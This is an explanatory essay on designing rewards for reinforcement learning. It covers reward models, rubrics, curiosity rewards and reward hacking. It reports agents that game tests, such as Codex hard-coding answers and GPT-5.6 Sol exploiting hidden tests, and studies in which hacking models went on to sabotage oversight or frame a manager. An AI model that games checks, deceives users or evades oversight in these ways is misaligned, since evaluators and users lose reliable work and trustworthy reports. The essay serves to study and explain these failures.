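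Developers also have reasons to want frozen weights. Transformer points out that if every conversation changed a model, malicious users could teach it to be racist. Epoch AI notes that a model able to learn on the job could acquire dangerous abilities after passing its safety tests. If weights changed in use, a developer would have to keep testing every version its customers' work produced, for as long as they used it.

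## Specifying the reward

A system needs some way of telling good work from bad, whether it learns on the job or practises before release. Turing's teacher could watch the machine and press a button, but a developer who trains a model on millions of attempts needs a reward function, a rule that turns each attempt into a number. The rule is easy to write for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but much harder to write for a letter of condolence.

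### Can one number express a goal?

Most work on RL assumes what Sutton called the reward hypothesis. It holds that pursuing any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time:

value of a policy = E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …]

Here *r*₁ is the reward for the first step, *r*₂ the reward for the second, and γ the discount factor. E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step counts as 8.1.

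In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles on histories. They prove that a suitable reward exists, with the discount factor γ allowed to vary from step to step, if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
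|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The designer can rank any two prospects or call them equal | Pursue justice and mercy, with no way of weighing one against the other |
| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Prefer each of three routes to the next, in a circle |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of C to both A and B does not change which is better | Make as many trips as possible within a limit on total risk |
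| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | Never accept any chance of a death in order to save time |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two futures may shrink the difference between them, by that step's γ, but cannot reverse it | Have curry for dinner, unless lunch was curry |

Practical goals can easily break independence. Suppose a taxi firm wants as many trips as possible while keeping the daily chance of an accident below 1 percent. A careful plan gives 10 trips at a risk of 0.5 percent and a fast plan gives 15 trips at 1.5 percent, so the firm prefers the careful plan. Now suppose the firm tosses a coin each morning and leaves the taxi in the garage on tails. The fast plan's overall risk falls to 0.75 percent, which is within the limit, and it averages 7.5 trips a day against 5, so the firm now prefers the fast plan.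 No single reward of this form can produce both choices. The firm could subtract a penalty for accidents instead, but it would have to decide how many trips an accident is worth.

The fifth condition matters because it lets the reward depend only on the latest step. Researchers call this a Markov reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes tasks that no such reward can express. One is essentially to go back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and always press red in one room and blue in the other. It doesn't matter which room gets which color. For both arrangements to earn the maximum reward, red and blue must be equally good choices in each room. But then a system that presses red in both rooms also earns the maximum, even though it fails the task.

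Adding memory solves this problem, because a reward function can distinguish the arrangements if the system's observations include the last button it pressed. A verifier that reads the complete record of an attempt can also distinguish them, so the limitation is not very serious for language models, which usually receive one reward at the end of an attempt.

Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. The designer of a general system may therefore need to know where it will operate. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) finds further limits for goals that involve several objectives, risk aversion, or what a system could do as well as what it does.

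### Is reward enough?

The reward hypothesis is about expressing goals. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the bolder claim that intelligence itself can arise from maximising a reward, even a simple one, in a rich enough environment. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves. The paper suggests that even a reward of 1 for every round pebble collected could lead a good enough learner to study tides, persuade people to help and found a pebble-collecting company. Its best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned openings, tactics and endgames in Go from a reward based only on who won.

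If Silver and colleagues are right, developers can choose almost any reward and still get intelligence, but the choice determines whether the result is useful. Rewarding an agent only for collecting pebbles, for example, would produce intelligence devoted to a task nobody needs done. Their claim is also about what maximising the reward would require, and they don't guarantee how much experience a learner would need. A beginner rewarded only for pebbles would get very little information about how to run a company. It also could not gather experience on a real beach as fast as AlphaZero, which could play millions of quick games against itself.

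Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object that intelligent systems have to balance several goals, and that a single number may represent these goals badly. The usual method multiplies the score for each goal by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose one taxi service scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 for both. If the weights add up to 1, the third service always totals 4, while the better of the other two totals at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the third service, although many passengers would prefer it.

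This argument is good against weighted sums but weaker against single-number rewards in general. A designer could use the lower of the two scores as the reward, and the balanced service would then get the higher reward. The objection holds fully for strict priorities, such as putting any gain in safety ahead of every gain in speed, which in general no single number can represent. Vamplew and colleagues also point out that a system with separate scores can adjust quickly when priorities change. A taxi service that had recorded only totals would have to relearn its job if the firm gave more weight to energy use. Developers can get some of this benefit by recording the scores separately and combining them only for the training update.

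### Writing the rule as code

The oldest method is to write the reward function by hand. For a walking robot, an engineer might give points for matching the commanded speed and subtract points for jerky movement. Every term needs a weight, and a small change can ruin the result. In *CurricuLLM*, Ryu, Liao and colleagues (2024) added a bonus for staying upright to an established reward for a simulated humanoid, and the robot learned to stand still and ignore its commands.

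The main experiment used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to write the reward. The model first broke the task into easier stages, such as keeping balance and then walking slowly. For each stage it wrote several reward functions, and the robot trained on each. The language model then compared statistics from the results and chose the version to carry into the next stage. The final task was to follow random speed commands of up to 2 metres per second in each direction.

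| Reward | Average error in speed (m/s) | Spread | Failed within 2 seconds (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.41 | 0.10 | 7.3 |
| Written by the model in stages | 0.46 | 0.38 | 8.8 |
| Written by the model in one go | 1.13 | 0.57 | 28.6 |
| Written by people, with bonus for staying upright | 1.37 | 0.66 | 0.5 |

On average, the staged rewards nearly matched the human design, but their results varied much more. Ryu and colleagues also helped by adding hand-written terms to discourage sliding feet and rapid, jerky actions. The last row shows the danger of judging a reward by one measure, since the robot that fell least often performed its task worst.

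More recently, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, used an agent that rewrites its own program and keeps the versions that score well. In one experiment, the agent wrote reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot, and the search judged them by how well the robot learned to walk. The agent was then tested separately on writing rewards for jumping. Making the walking task harder as the search went on raised the average jumping score from 0.31 to 0.37. With this change, all five searches produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without it. These results suggest that skill at writing one reward can carry over to another, though five searches is a small sample.

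Writing reward code now costs little, but testing it still takes a lot of computing. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related system, Eurekaverse, which writes training terrain for robots. A full run costs about $15 in language-model fees and then takes about a day on eight graphics chips. Models that write reward code mainly save engineers' time on tasks where someone can already measure success. Walking speed, for example, is easy to measure, so a bad reward shows up quickly. The same method would not reveal whether a reward generated for good teaching actually rewarded it.

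For mathematics and programming, developers can avoid most of this design work by basing the reward on a test with a known answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that the usefulness of such rewards depends on having an answer to check against. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, says they can't be used for the vast majority of real-world tasks.

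### Learning a reward from comparisons

People who cannot define a good letter can often tell which of two letters is better. Developers collect many such choices and train a second model, a reward model, to give every answer a score *s*. The scores predict people's choices through the Bradley-Terry formula:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*s*A − *s*B))

If two answers have equal scores, people prefer each one 50 percent of the time. If the scores differ by 1, people prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73 percent of the time, and if they differ by 2, about 88 percent. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change these percentages.

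Training uses the same kind of error as next-token prediction, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the formula gives to the person's actual choice. If the reward model scores two letters at 2 and 1 and the person picks the first, the error is 0.31. If the person picks the second, the error is 1.31, and training moves the scores closer together. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of new answers without further human work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to write a reward for by hand.

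The formula assumes that everyone's judgements fit one scale. Suppose three raters rank three letters as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the majority's preferences break the transitivity condition. The reward model can do no better than give all three letters the same score. In practice, developers usually have thousands of raters whose disagreements partly cancel out. The resulting score reflects the preferences of an average rater, who may not resemble any particular user.

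Raters also see an answer but rarely its consequences. They can tell whether a business plan is clear and sounds sensible, but not whether the business would survive.

### Marking with a rubric

A rubric breaks quality into separate criteria, as an examiner's marking scheme does, and a language model decides whether an answer meets each one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual way of combining the decisions. Each criterion has a weight, and some describe faults. Ignoring minus signs on the weights,

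reward = (weights of merits present + weights of faults avoided) ÷ total weight

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 2 for asking about current medicines and 3 for not inventing a drug dose. An answer that does everything except ask about medicines scores 8 out of 10, or 0.8. A blank answer scores 0.3 because it doesn't invent a dose. A developer who did not want to reward blank answers would have to change the rubric.

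Rubrics make the designer's wishes explicit, which helps when experts disagree with a score. They can also reward several different good answers to the same question. But they require many judgments. Scoring 64 attempts at a task on seven criteria takes 448 decisions before a single training update. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore investigates whether much smaller models can do the judging. *Judging the Judges* (2026) keeps the rubric fixed and uses several judges together as the training signal. Most earlier research had concentrated on the rubrics, although even a perfect rubric gives bad rewards if the judge misreads the answers.

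Developers can use rubrics alongside other rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites a study in which combining checkable answers for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than either method alone.

### Rewards from the world

A developer could also base the reward on real-world results. An online shop can find out within a day which of two product descriptions sells more, so sales can serve as a reward. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose building AI around signals of this kind. They argue that AI is running out of new things to learn from human data, and that a rater who judges an idea before anyone tries it can reward only what already looks good. They would prefer to reward an idea for its results, such as a cake recipe for how the cake tastes.

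In one proposal, an agent works over months or years and learns from the measured consequences of its actions. A fitness assistant might use heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and a Spanish tutor might use exam results. A neural network would combine these measurements into a reward suited to the user's request. The user would occasionally report how satisfied they were, and the network would be adjusted to match, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning from the measurements.

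This would free a system from the limits of its raters' knowledge. But useful signals often arrive late and have many causes. Patients lose weight on a good diet but also when they are seriously ill, so a health assistant would need better measurements or many more patients to tell good advice from bad. The proposal is most convincing where results are quick and plentiful, which is also where developers can already build practice environments.

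Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, objects on other grounds in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He expects that such an agent could become extremely capable, but argues that nobody knows how to write a reward in this scheme that would make the agent care about the user rather than the measurements and the user's expressions of approval. The agent might raise both by deceiving or pressuring the user. Correcting the reward through user feedback would not solve this, because the agent would have a reason to control the feedback too.

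Silver and Sutton can reply that people will notice trouble and adjust the reward gradually, as they do with other imperfect incentives. That is reasonable for a fitness assistant that can only send messages, but much less so for a system that plans and persuades better than its users. Byrnes's objection is therefore serious, but it concerns what a capable agent would do with its abilities, not whether rewards from the world would produce them.

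### Work without an answer key

It is hard to tell how well these methods work on tasks whose answers cannot be checked, because measuring the improvement also requires a judge. The most reliable experiments train with a rubric and then test on something a program can verify.

*Autorubric* (2026) did this for following complicated instructions. Its 402 prompts had an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria each. During training, the average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass over the prompts and then declined. On a separate test that a program can mark, scores held steady or improved for eight of nine types of instruction, with the largest gain, 4.5 percentage points, in punctuation. The improvement is modest, and following punctuation instructions is very different from exercising professional judgement.

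In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), experts graded a small sample of rewritten search queries, and the researchers turned the experts' judgements into a rubric. The trained system scored 74.0 and 83.9 on two measures of retrieval, compared with 67.9 and 80.6 for a model given only examples in its prompt. The researchers expect the method to extend to law and medicine but tested it on one search dataset.

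Iacob and colleagues tried learned reviewers on harder tasks. In programming, where tests exist, they added a learned code reviewer to the search for better agents. The best agent then passed 82.1 percent of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0 percent without the reviewer. A learned reviewer can evidently detect useful things that tests miss. They also used learned reviewers to improve agents that write scientific papers, for which there is no test. The papers' acceptance rate with a panel of reviewers rose from 21.8 to 40.5 percent.

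That panel consisted of AI agents, so the second result shows that the papers became more convincing to AI reviewers. They may also have become better science, but only experts or attempts to replicate the findings could establish that. Reviewers selected only for agreement with human decisions were too lenient towards AI-generated papers. The researchers reduced this bias by favouring reviewers that rejected AI-generated papers an earlier reviewer had accepted.

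Judging physical work is no easier. Li and colleagues report that the best of thirteen vision-language judges had a balanced accuracy of only 0.77 at deciding whether a robot had handled an object successfully. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on real successes and its accuracy on real failures, so guessing scores 0.5. Suppose a judge is right 77 percent of the time on both, and a robot succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts. The judge would pass 77 of the successes and 207 of the failures, so only 27 percent of the attempts it rewarded would be successes.

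A robot could still learn from this judge if the mistakes were random. A success would earn an average reward of 0.77 and a failure 0.23, so more practice would make up for the noise. Systematic mistakes are much worse. If the judge regularly passes attempts in which the gripper hides the object from the camera, training will make the robot hide it more often.

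## When a system earns reward without doing the task

A robot that learns to hide an object from its judge is reward hacking, which means earning high reward without accomplishing the intended task.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, each with a written specification and a set of tests that the agent could run as often as it liked. A second set, which the agent never saw, combined the same features as a real user would. One task was to write a compiler that translates programs in the language C into instructions a processor can run. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through a compiler already installed on the machine and saved the results in a table of 2,900 lines. Its own "compiler" recognised each test program and printed the saved answer. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

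Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search program managing the run kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it kept the table. RL that rewarded the share of visible tests passed would also have favoured the table.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists other hacks in software tasks, such as changing the tests or the expected results. But some undeserved passes involve no exploit. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote all seven requested tests but put them in the wrong file, and attributes the pass to a fault in the task or its verifier. Deliberate exploits were rare in *SpecBench*. More often, an agent wrote each feature of a database separately, passed every visible test, and failed when a query used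 several features together. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between the two pass rates the "reward hacking gap", although much of it comes from unfinished work.

### Why more optimisation widens the gap

A proxy reward is a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Suppose it equals an answer's true quality plus a random error, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a developer generates 10 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, its reward will average 2.2 above the mean, but its quality only 1.1 above. With 1,000 answers, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. Half of each gain in reward comes from the random error, so the gap between reward and quality roughly doubles, even though quality still improves.

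Quality can fall when answers can exploit a flaw in the verifier. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 finds a trick that guarantees full marks. A developer who keeps the best of 10 attempts will almost never select one that uses the trick, but a developer who keeps the best of 50,000 will have at least one such attempt 99 percent of the time. RL adds to the problem because training makes the trick more common each time it earns a high reward.

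Researchers disagree about how much verifier errors matter. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), some evidence suggests that RL tolerates a verifier with up to 20 percent noise, while other studies find that training amplifies hacking. The paper's own experiments help reconcile these findings. Hacking increased when the same shortcut worked on more of the prompts, and the effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. A consistent error pulls shared weights in the same direction every time, whereas scattered errors pull them in different directions.

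It also matters whether a verifier errs by being too generous or too strict. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used tasks in which a program could calculate the true reward exactly, and introduced faults into the verifier one at a time. In every replication run, systems trained with an over-generous verifier earned less true reward than those trained with the exact one.

### The 2022 experiment on reward models

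The best-known measurements of this effect come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges, because asking people to judge answers throughout training would have cost too much. They used the gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

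For RL, the gold scores followed the formula

gold score = *d* × (α − β ln *d*)

Here *d* measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point, α sets the early gain, and β sets the later loss. The score peaks where ln *d* equals α/β − 1 and returns to its starting level where ln *d* equals α/β, so the whole gain would be gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, were less prone to over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy was hardly better than chance. Using a larger language model did not make over-optimisation worse. A common safeguard, which penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

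Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that learned from short answers to prefer longer ones may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They also warn against extrapolating their curves, because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Because the gold model was only a stand-in for human judgment, the experiment could not measure how often people mistake a convincing answer for a good one.

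*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested newer models with rubrics and used a panel of three frontier models to check the verifier's decisions. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the panel unanimously rejected 39 percent of newly earned credits on medical questions early in training and 65 percent by the end. The model's score on an outside medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, the panel rejected 15 to 21 percent, and the rate did not trend upward. The outside benchmark score was still rising when training ended.

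But the stronger verifier could not make up for what the rubrics left out. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular points.

### Measuring a model that cheats

Hacking also makes it harder to find out what a finished model can do. METR (2026) measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that the model completes half the time. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the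 hidden tests. The estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the tests' reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The largest is at least 24 times the smallest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when a person is barefoot and over 3,000 when the same person wears boots.

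The way cheating is scored can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, with two honest successes, four honest failures and four cheats. Its success rate is 20 percent if the cheats count as failures, 33 percent if they are left out, and 60 percent if they count as successes. Only the last figure would put tasks of this length within the model's horizon. None of the three methods shows whether the model could have done the work honestly. With GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out the cheats also removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks.

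METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, but this independent evaluator had to rely partly on other test results from OpenAI, the model's developer, as well as on the long-term trend. METR found some reassurance in how openly the model cheated, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

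### Does learning to cheat affect other behaviour?

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Anthropic told models about loopholes in coding environments, through prompts or training documents, and then trained them in those environments. According to later researchers, models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research, without being trained to. Anthropic largely prevented these other behaviors by telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting.

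Two replications in 2026 had different results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, used openly available models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. The models usually learned to hack, but they did not consistently misbehave in other ways. In one test, an AI trading assistant gains influence if a human manager is caught breaking the rules. A small Olmo model framed the manager in 65 percent of trials in one run and 39 percent in another. The largest GPT-OSS model changed little after learning to hack from hints in its prompt. Inoculation prompting had no clear benefit.

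Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) came closer to Anthropic's result. They trained the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution could not pass. By the end the model was hacking nearly every time. Its misbehaviour on separate tests rose as it learned to hack, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to. Inoculation prompting kept misbehaviour close to the level in the runs where the model never learned to hack.

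Before RL, they also trained the model on 56,000 documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described hacking approvingly, but after RL it misbehaved more than models that had not been trained on the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already linked cheating with bad character, and that the documents did not break the link.

An earlier OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), also had mixed results. A version of o3-mini that had learned to hack was more likely to sabotage oversight, but GPT-4o trained on examples of hacking showed no misalignment on the main measure. These studies show that learning to cheat can make a model misbehave in other ways, but they don't show that it usually does. Whether it does seems to depend on both the model and the training instructions.

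### Defences and their measured effects

Developers can repair the verifier, check its decisions with other verifiers, or change what the model learns from a successful hack. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested the last approach by training two small Qwen models with an instruction that pointed to the loophole. Both models hacked almost every time with the instruction but hardly ever after the researchers removed it.

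| Defence | Where tested | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger verifier | Medical questions | Wrongly earned new credits at 15–21 percent, against as much as 65 percent | *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* |
| Visible tests that combine features | Database program | Gap between visible and hidden tests fell from 35 to 9 points | Zhao and colleagues |
| Visible tests that combine features | C compiler | Gap rose by 25 points | Zhao and colleagues |
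| Changed instructions | Two small Qwen models | Hacking almost vanished once the instruction was gone | *Countdown-Code* |
| Changed instructions | Llama 3.3 | Little wider misbehaviour | Jose and Stastny |
| Changed instructions | Small Olmo model | No clear benefit | Golechha and colleagues |
| Repaired environment | Llama 3.3 | Little wider misbehaviour | Jose and Stastny |

Better tests help most when the agent could already do the work but had no reason to. The compiler's features were hard to combine, and the extra tests imposed conflicting requirements on tightly connected code.

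Changing the instructions may limit what a model learns from cheating, but the model still gets no practice at the task when it cheats. The protection may also be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can leave misbehaviour hidden until something in the context triggers it.

Using several verifiers works well only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three verifiers each pass 10 percent of bad answers, and an answer earns reward only if all three pass it. One bad answer in 1,000 gets through if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten gets through if they all make the same mistakes. Language models often do make the same mistakes. In the rubric experiments, the weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly identical. Both often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion.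 Earlier research cited in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found that combining reward models reduces hacking but does not eliminate it.

Held-out checks, which never affect the reward, can show a developer when to stop training. Developers cannot safely add them to the reward, because the model would then optimise for them too. Even choosing the version of a model with the best held-out score makes the check somewhat less reliable, so developers need to replace it from time to time.

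### How far better grading can go

The evidence is mixed on whether reward hacking declines as models improve. Zhao and colleagues found smaller *SpecBench* gaps in stronger models, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, had the highest cheating rate METR had detected. The results probably differ because the two studies measured different things. Most of the *SpecBench* gap came from programs whose parts did not work together, and more capable models write better programs. METR counted exploits, which more capable models are better at finding. Zhao and colleagues also cite a benchmark on which RL raised the rate of exploits from 0.6 to 13.9 percent.

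When a program can check the result exactly and the developer can fix loopholes as they appear, reward hacking mostly makes training more expensive. Unfixed loopholes can also harm outsiders, as in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

When the verifier is another model or a rubric, reward hacking limits how much RL can improve a model. A better verifier raises that limit, as the medical experiments show, but it has to keep improving as the policy learns to exploit it. RL can take a model far beyond human ability at chess because the rules determine who has won, but it can improve a model's business plans only as long as the judges can distinguish good plans from those that merely sound convincing.

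Longer tasks make this harder. In *SpecBench*, the gap among the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some large programs had small gaps. But the parts of a large program can interact in many more ways than anyone is likely to test, and the projects developers most want to automate are large.

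## Curiosity and other built-in drives

An intrinsic reward comes from the learner's own program rather than from outside tests, rubrics or human raters. For example, the program might reward the learner whenever it encounters something new. Because such rewards don't require an assigned task, they could let a system learn where nobody has defined success. Animals seem to have many intrinsic rewards built in, and some researchers believe that a generally intelligent machine will need them too.

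### Rewarding surprise

The usual way to build curiosity is to train a second network alongside the policy. The second network predicts what the agent will observe after each action, and the agent's reward is the size of the mistake:

curiosity reward = (predicted observation − actual observation)²

The agent gets a large curiosity reward for going through an unopened door, until it has done so often enough for the network to predict what lies behind it. It gets almost no reward for exploring a familiar corridor.

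Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 games and simulations with no reward except curiosity. The agents outscored random play in 70 to 75 percent of the Atari games, depending on how they encoded the screen, although points played no part in their training. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, breaking bricks makes new patterns and losing brings back the familiar full wall, so the agent learned to keep the ball in play. Curiosity also helped agents find a reward placed in the last room of a nine-room maze. Agents without curiosity never reached it, while curious agents usually learned to reach it every time.

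Burda and colleagues suggest that rewarding novelty leads agents towards a high score because game designers put interesting things in the direction of progress. In a few games, though, the agents did worse than random play. Nobody designs an office or a laboratory to put novelties next to useful results, which limits what the game results prove.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced a simpler measure of novelty, known as RND. One network, the target, has random weights that never change, and turns each screen into a list of numbers. Another, the predictor, trains on the screens the agent has seen and tries to reproduce those numbers. The intrinsic reward for a screen *x* is

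*i*(*x*) = ‖*f̂*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)‖²

where *f*(*x*) is the target's output, *f̂*(*x*) is the predictor's, and the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences. Suppose the target turns a new room into 0.3 and 0.8, and the predictor outputs 0 and 0. The reward is 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.73. After many visits the predictor outputs 0.3 and 0.7, and the reward falls to 0.01. The target's numbers have no meaning of their own. They only show whether the predictor has trained on similar screens.

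The best-known test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The table lists average final scores for this game and five others with sparse rewards.

| Game | No bonus | Curiosity from prediction error | RND | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
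| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

To the researchers' knowledge, no earlier method had beaten the average person at Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. But RND made little or no difference in some of the other games, and most runs used 1.97 billion frames, which is over a year of play at 60 frames a second. RND also struggled to plan ahead. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the player must save two of the four keys for the last two doors, giving up the immediate points for opening easier ones. The agent rarely found this strategy. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND can handle short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not exploration that takes coordinated decisions over a long time.

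### The noisy television

A serious flaw of curiosity based on prediction error is that it rewards an agent for watching random noise. If the maze contains a television showing random static, the network can never learn to predict it. Similarly, the best prediction for a fair coin that shows 0 or 1 is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. As the rest of the maze becomes familiar, the static becomes the best source of reward, and the agent stays in front of the screen. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes this as reward hacking, since the agent collects reward but learns nothing.

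The *Large-Scale Study* put such a television in its maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal. The same thing happened by accident in Montezuma's Revenge, and it accounts for the score of 400 in the table. The researchers had made the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action at random. Near a doorway, the agent could not predict whether one more step would lead into the next room, so it went back and forth between two rooms.

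*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the problem and its first solution to work by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. His solution rewards progress in place of error:

curiosity reward = error before learning − error after learning

The coin now earns 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, while a puzzle whose error falls from 0.25 to 0.10 earns 0.15. This is a better definition of curiosity, but measuring progress in a large system takes a lot of computation. RND avoids part of the problem with less computation, because its target always gives the same numbers for the same screen, but a television that never repeated an image could still keep producing new screens and therefore rewards.

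*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) again uses progress as the reward and tests it in a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells always look the same, and the other half show a new random pattern of 200 bits on each visit. Even a perfect predictor would have an error of about 7.07 (√200 × 0.5) in the random half, so an agent rewarded for error alone would keep being rewarded for going back there.

Novelty rewards have other weaknesses. According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), RND depends on a good choice of the initial random network, and its reward fades as the predictor gets better at screens it has not seen. Once RND agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they also often did dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that risky situations stay novel because they are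 hard to get into. In a game, the agent may lose a life this way, but a robot with the same reward could injure someone.

### A brain with a built-in teacher

Young animals pose a similar problem, because they have to learn useful things without anyone to set their rewards. Byrnes offers a theory of how brains do this in *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* (revised in 2026). His "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex and the cerebellum, makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume. Like a network with random weights, it produces nothing useful at first and learns during the animal's life. The "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is mostly innate. It runs reflexes such as vomiting and sends rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem. On this account, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status largely because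 their steering circuits reward different things.

Byrnes argues that each part needs its own sensory processing. For a mouse, a dark shape that expands in the upper part of its view often means a diving bird, and the mouse must run the first time it sees one. The genome cannot connect this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its patterns from experience and nobody could know in advance which of its neurons, if any, will respond to such shapes. The mouse therefore has a separate, innate detector in the brainstem. But innate detectors cannot cover everything worth recognising. The smell of one particular tree, for example, may be useful to an animal, but evolution could not have prepared for it. Byrnes says he would put both visual systems into an AGI, although some writers see having two as clumsy design.

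This leaves the puzzle of how learned ideas can trigger innate reactions. People feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, yet no innate circuit can recognise a scientist. Byrnes's proposed answer, as the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explains in the magazine Asterisk, is a set of circuits called Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one innate reaction from activity in the Learning Subsystem.

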